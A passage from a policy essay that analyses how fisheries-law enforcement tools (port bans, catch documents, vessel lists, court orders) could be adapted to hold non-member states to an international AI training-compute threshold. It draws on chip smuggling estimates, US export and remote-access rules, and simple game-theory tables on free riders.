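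Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can reduce the danger by making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities, and developing better cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles. They also favour inspections and understandings against fortifying data centres. They estimate that burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. These are sensible precautions, but the inspections and understandings require the kind of agreement that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary, and a state that rejected them would again be an outsider.

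Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member take "necessary and proportionate" action against a state or group, whether or not the target has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. This can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Force should be a last resort outside emergencies. A member that acts must publicly explain its purpose and targets, and stop once the threat has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate.

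Scher and colleagues answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that states will defend themselves whether or not a treaty allows it. They think written rules make the threat clearer, and so more likely to deter, and also limit abuse.

The rules would protect Calder less than they appear to. Under Article II, members assume that unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. If Calder used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a weather model, members could treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though Calder had never accepted the limit. Calder could not use the agreement's dispute procedure, which is open only to members. The Executive Council reviews each attack, but it decides by consensus, so if the United States struck Calder's data centre, it could block a finding that the strike was unnecessary.

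Calder would keep its rights under the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force with narrow exceptions. One exception is self-defence under Article 51, which Scher and colleagues argue may have to cover pre-emptive action because superintelligence could develop so quickly. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which does not describe training a model, and many governments reject a right to strike long before an attack. Members could promise not to call a strike on Calder aggression, but under Article 103 their Charter duties would prevail over that promise, and Calder would not have agreed to it.

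## Which fisheries tools could hold an outside state to a training threshold

Calder's six trawlers fished in waters that belong to no state, but if Calder trains an AI system past an agreed threshold, it will probably use a data centre on its own soil, where its government decides what is lawful and who may enter. Members of an AI agreement would have to adapt every fisheries tool to that difference, and some tools adapt much better than others.

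### Training on a state's own territory

Article 8(4) of the Agreement restricts access to a fish stock that nobody owns, but AI training has no such shared stock. Calder needs no other state's permission to run computers it already has, so members can deny it access only to inputs they control, mainly new chips, the machines that make them, and computers that members' companies rent out.

General international law fills part of the gap. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The ICJ applied this duty in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters. A state must also use due diligence to prevent significant environmental damage across borders, a duty the ICJ applied to greenhouse gases in its 2025 climate opinion. Both duties are customary law, so Calder cannot avoid them by staying outside a treaty.

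The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities cover those with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger of superintelligence. Before authorizing such an activity, a state must assess the risk and notify and consult the states the activity could affect.

Calder could follow all these steps and still train its system. If consultations fail, it must take the other states' interests into account, but those states have no veto under the articles. Calder could also dispute the risk by pointing out that EU law lets developers train at ten times the MIRI draft's strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which might include an AI system disabling a neighbour's power grid but would not include Calder merely gaining a commercial lead.

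Like the Convention's duty to cooperate on fish, the duty to prevent harm therefore requires serious effort from every state but sets no number. A court might use a threshold to decide what due diligence means, much as the South China Sea tribunal used the endangered species treaty, but only if nearly all states had already accepted that threshold.

### Join, comply or abstain

Meridia must respect the quotas of a body it never joined because it accepted a broader treaty that requires this. The MIRI draft has no such broader treaty, so a state either becomes a full member or takes on no duties. Governments could add a treaty in which each party promises to join the body that sets the threshold, apply the threshold without joining, or keep large training runs off its territory.

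Most governments would give up little by promising to abstain from training runs above the threshold, because nobody plans one in their country. The promise would still matter, since a developer can move a run abroad much as a shipowner changes flags. Data centres in Southeast Asia already do a lot of computing for Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes how Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, installed Nvidia servers in the region and rented them to Alibaba and others. A host state that had made the promise would break it by allowing a run above the threshold, whoever the customer was.

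The promise would mean little without supervision. A rule modelled on Article 18(2) would let a state license a large data centre only if it could monitor what happened there. Malaysia has taken a step in this direction. Its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This tool is least effective against a government that wants its own powerful system, because that government has the strongest reason not to sign.

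### Consent to inspection in advance

Ostland's inspectors could board the *Corvina* without entering Meridia, but to inspect a data centre they would have to enter another state's territory. The advance consent would therefore need to cover visas, access to buildings and the protection of trade secrets. States have accepted similar inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, although no member appears to have used this power since the treaty took effect in 1997.

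Inspecting a data center would also reveal less than inspecting a fishing vessel. Inspectors can weigh the fish on board and compare the total with the logbook. Chips carry no trace of past work, and an operator can delete the records and copy the finished model elsewhere. Inspectors would have to arrive during the training run or rely on records that the operator could not alter. The three working days that Article 21 gives a flag State to respond would be too long, because 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

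If Calder has consented to nothing, members can only monitor it from outside. Electricity use is the best clue to the size of its computing clusters. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites, but a cluster of 1,000 is easier to hide because it needs no more power than a large hospital.

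Power figures can also show that chips are not where their owner claims. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. The mismatch suggests that many of them went elsewhere, though it doesn't show where.

Even a seller with full sales records can lose track of its chips. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Although Megaspeed gave it access, Nvidia at first found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all the chips after visiting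 more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

### Closed ports and denied chips

Calder's trawlers need only one willing port, and many coastal states might offer one, but an AI developer has far fewer chip suppliers. In June 2026 testimony, Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1 to 2 percent as much.

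Members can also withhold what a state needs to make its own chips. In December 2024 the United States added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The controls also cover some goods made outside the United States. Memory is one of China's main difficulties. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a generation of it that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Fisheries law has no equivalent, since regional bodies do not stop shipyards from selling trawlers to outsiders.

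Denying a state chips can prevent a training run, whereas a port ban reduces the value of fish that the crew has already caught. But a port ban can affect a trawler after every trip, since the trawler has to land its catch each time. Denial does little about chips that a state bought before the agreement began, because a chip that has reached Calder keeps working for years.

Smugglers also get around it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press reports of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other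 multiplies the number of resellers in China by what each probably sells.

Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, and this uncertainty explains most of the range. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), was just as uncertain. It was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Estimates of illegal fishing have the same weakness.

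Members' commercial interests can weaken the denial further. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Members also have little leverage over a government that already turns their chips away. Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed their sale, and Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked them to favour domestic chips. Chan likewise testified in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency.

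So far US controls have limited China's computing power more than the performance of its models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models perform about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, often a rival's. Fishing has no equivalent, because a vessel cannot save effort by copying another vessel's catch.

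These controls are a poor test of whether denying chips could persuade a state to accept a threshold. They are meant to keep China behind no matter what it does, so China cannot end them by training less. An agreement would have to offer Calder chips as soon as Calder complied, and Calder would have to believe the offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers both strict enforcement and a transactional approach to China, and expects US policy to settle somewhere between them. Under such a policy, Calder could not easily tell what it would gain by complying.

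### Computing rented abroad

A developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computers abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power for AI in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress had expected the rented share of China's total AI computing power to reach a third by the end of 2027.

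That forecast predates a new rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS (2026), the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

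The rule counts computing as significant above the power of about 750 H100s. That cutoff suits a policy of slowing a rival's whole industry, but it is much too high to enforce the MIRI draft's strict limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days, so a customer could rent slightly fewer and still pass the limit within a month. To enforce a training threshold, members would have to add up each customer's computation over time and across rental companies.

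The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. There may be gaps abroad too, as an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen might be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The US government has warned that it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, a measure similar to the EU's red card.

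The rule goes further legally than a port ban, because the United States is regulating what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia with chips it has already bought, whereas Ostland regulates conduct in its own port. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this business, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sceptical of this claim. Members of an agreement would have a stronger legal basis if the host country had consented, or if buyers accepted limits on use in the original sales contract.

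Members may not want to stop renting computing power to outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that the United States might have left cloud access open deliberately, partly because it let officials see what Chinese companies were doing and could later serve as leverage. A developer that rents from a member has to run its training where the member can see and interrupt it. Monitored rentals below the training threshold would probably hold an outsider to it better than a complete ban, which would encourage the outsider to build its own data centres.

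### Catch documents and chip registries

A catch document follows fish from the vessel to the importer. A chip registry would record each AI chip when it left the factory, then every later owner and location until the chip was destroyed. In some ways this would be easier than tracking fish, because a few factories make all the most advanced chips and each chip sells for thousands of dollars. But members would have to track each chip for years, whereas fish need no tracking after they are eaten.

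A registry could not rely on papers alone and would need someone at the destination to confirm repeatedly that the chips were still there. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an indictment against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies to send the servers on to China. A packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but according to the indictment, an associate soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

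Chips could also report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill listed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, would require location checks on chips that US companies export.

Officials can compare the importer's and exporter's trade records, as they do with fish. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs offices sometimes record the same goods under different values or countries of origin. Kondi (2026) also used trade and company records in *Covert Compute* to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

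A registry records where a chip is but not what it computes, so members would still need inspections or usage records. The registry would also start with large gaps. If 660,000 H100-equivalents have already reached China illegally, an operator would need only about 1,000 of them (0.15 percent) to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days.

### Lists of vessels, companies and data centres

The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed and two subsidiaries, after authorities had investigated the company for more than two years. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The listing can block new shipments of chips but does not recover those already delivered.

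A listed trawler keeps its hull number when its flag changes, but the owner of a listed company can register a new company in a few days. Members would do better to list data centres and individual chips than companies alone. A data centre cannot move to another country, and its power lines and cooling equipment make it expensive to replace. A listing should also cover the real owner, since several cases that Grunewald describes involved little-known companies ordering far more chips than their business seemed to need.

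Members could instead list the companies they trust and put the burden of proof on everyone else, as NAFO did with vessels it saw in its area. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the new US rule, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an "approved" or "authorized" company designed them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must treat a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers as a warning sign. This approach saves members from proving each violation, but it also burdens some honest companies. Israeli designers, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" because of where they are based.

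Fisheries procedures are fairer in one respect than the Entity List, which one government controls. A regional body usually invites the flag State to respond before the members adopt a final list. If an AI body wanted other governments to enforce its decisions, it would need a draft list, a right of reply and clear conditions for removal.

### A court order and a training run

Compulsory dispute settlement would need Calder's consent, as any judgment against a state does. If Calder and a member had both accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, the member could sue Calder for breaching the customary duty to prevent harm. Otherwise no court could hear the claim.

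Even a court with jurisdiction might act too late. ITLOS issued its southern bluefin tuna order four weeks after the request, which is fast for an international court. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the strict limit in less than half that time, and 100,000 would need about three hours. The largest training runs last months, so a court could interrupt one if members discovered it early, but it could not stop a run that only just exceeded the limit.

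A late order also achieves less in AI training than in fishing. ITLOS could tell Japan to deduct its experimental catch from its quota, but a finished AI model has no equivalent deduction. A court can order the model's deletion, but Calder could keep a hidden copy, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it had.

Parties could agree in advance that if one of them challenges another's training run, the run will be suspended until a tribunal rules. A rival might abuse this to delay ordinary research, so the treaty would need short deadlines and compensation for unfounded complaints. Members could also sue while a large data centre is still being built. Construction takes many months, which leaves time for a hearing about the centre's purpose and the inspections that will be allowed there.

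### When a capability needs less computation

The tools that depend on chips weaken as training methods improve. The table shows the compute needed each year for a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, assuming the requirement falls to a third of the previous year's level, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The last column shows how many H100s would be enough to reach that capability in twelve days.

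| Years from now | Computation needed (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 330 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 |

After two years, the cluster would be close to the size that Scher and colleagues consider difficult to find even with the local government's help. After four years, it would fit in two servers. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further. Fishing vessels also become more efficient, but much more slowly.

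Members could lower the threshold each year, as the MIRI draft allows. They would then have to monitor more universities and ordinary businesses, and an outsider would need to smuggle fewer chips. The draft's limits on research into better training methods could slow progress among members, but not in Calder, whose researchers could publish their results for everyone. Chan adds that Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models partly because they lack computing power, so chip denial may speed up the search for cheaper methods.

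Denial would remain more useful against an outsider trying to build something beyond any existing system, since developers have usually used very large amounts of computation to reach a capability for the first time. It can delay such a project, perhaps by years, but it can't permanently keep a capability from outsiders when that capability gets cheaper to develop every year.

### The ten states with a gain from training

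In the earlier example, each state that restrains itself gives up 3 and adds 1 to the benefit of all ten. A free rider therefore gains 2. Suppose that training past the threshold also brings a state a private gain *g*, such as profits or military strength. If *n* other states restrain themselves and the free rider faces a penalty *p*, it ends up with *n* + *g* − *p*. By joining it would get *n* − 2. Staying out is worse when

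*n* + *g* − *p* < *n* − 2, which means *p* > 2 + *g*.

The table assumes that nine other states restrain themselves.

| Private gain *g* | Free rider's result without a penalty | Penalty needed if members always catch it | Penalty needed if they catch it a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | More than 2 | More than 8 |
| 5 | 14 | More than 7 | More than 28 |
| 50 | 59 | More than 52 | More than 208 |

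The last row is the difficult one. If Calder earns 40 a year from all its exports, members could block them all for a year and still not outweigh a gain of 50.

Denying Calder chips makes it less likely to complete the system. If its chance is only one in ten, its expected gain falls from 50 to 5, and a penalty of 8 would be enough to deter it. Members therefore need both chip denial and penalties when the possible gain is very large.

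The example also assumes that one free rider does limited damage. When one of the ten leaves, each of the other nine still gets 6. That assumption is realistic for a large fish stock, which can survive one extra fleet. But if a single dangerous system could harm everyone, the agreement may protect nobody unless every state complies. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

Suppose, then, that restraint is worth 10 to each state if all ten comply and nothing if any one of them does not.

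| | Each free rider removes 1 from everyone | One free rider removes the whole benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Each state if all ten join | 7 | 7 |
| Each of the nine if one stays out | 6 | −3 |
| The free rider, before any penalty | 9 + *g* | *g* |
| Penalty needed | More than 2 + *g* | More than *g* − 7 |

In the second case the nine would do better to abandon their restraint, since each would then get 0. The free rider also has less to gain, because it loses the shared benefit too. With a private gain of 5, it would rather join even without a penalty, but only if its government believes that its own training run is dangerous. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will expect 9 + *g*, as in the first case, and only a penalty above 2 + *g* will deter it. Persuading governments of the risk could therefore help a training agreement more than it helps a fishery.

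Real thresholds fall between the two cases. The MIRI limit leaves a wide safety margin, so one run slightly above it would probably do no harm. Still, members would need a much higher success rate than a regional fisheries body does. The almost 90 percent fall in the illegal toothfish catch was a great improvement, but if five outside states each had a 10 percent chance of building a dangerous system despite the controls, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

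### Whether a threshold would lock in a lead

A late developer could object that the leading states trained their largest systems before they proposed a limit. A ban on further training would leave those states' companies with the models, engineers and income they already have. Newcomers to a fishery make the same complaint about quotas based on past catches. India refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a weapon before 1967.

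Existing chip controls make the objection more credible. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sales. An American company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore receive chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The government can answer that it knows more about American buyers, but an agreement with a rule like Article 23(1), which forbids port States to discriminate against any State's vessels, could hardly allow this exemption.

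Supporters of a threshold can reply that, unlike a fishing quota, it sets the same limit for every state. The leading states give up most because only they could soon go far beyond it, while others may train up to the limit and narrow the gap. Exempting latecomers would also risk far more harm than granting them a fishing quota. If members give Meridia 2,000 tonnes of jack mackerel, they lose only that amount, but one exempt training run could produce the system that the threshold is meant to prevent.

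This reply is convincing if the leaders stop too, but not if they decide which training runs to approve and keep using systems that nobody else may build. The MIRI draft is vulnerable on approvals, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve other members' larger runs.

Better membership terms could answer much of the objection. Leading states could place models trained above the threshold under joint control, or retire them. All members could vote on changes to the threshold, with a quick appeal to independent experts, like the panel that upheld Russia's discrimination complaint in the South Pacific. Members could also guarantee buyers of any nationality chips for work below the threshold. Each of these terms would make the agreement slower to change or more expensive for the leading states, which might then refuse to sign.

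Shared benefits would also reduce the penalty members must impose. If membership brings benefits worth *b* that outsiders cannot get, a state that joins ends up with *n* − 2 + *b*, and the penalty has to exceed only 2 + *g* − *b*. With a private gain of 5 and benefits worth 4, the required penalty falls from 7 to 3. Cheap access to advanced models might be worth that much to a country with no AI industry, but it would be far too little to offset a private gain of 50.

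If the leading states offer members computing power but host it themselves so that they can withdraw it, a poorer member will depend on them for the technology that was supposed to reduce the leading states' advantage. To limit this dependence, several countries could share the hosting, and the treaty could let them cut a member off only after an independent finding that it had broken the threshold.
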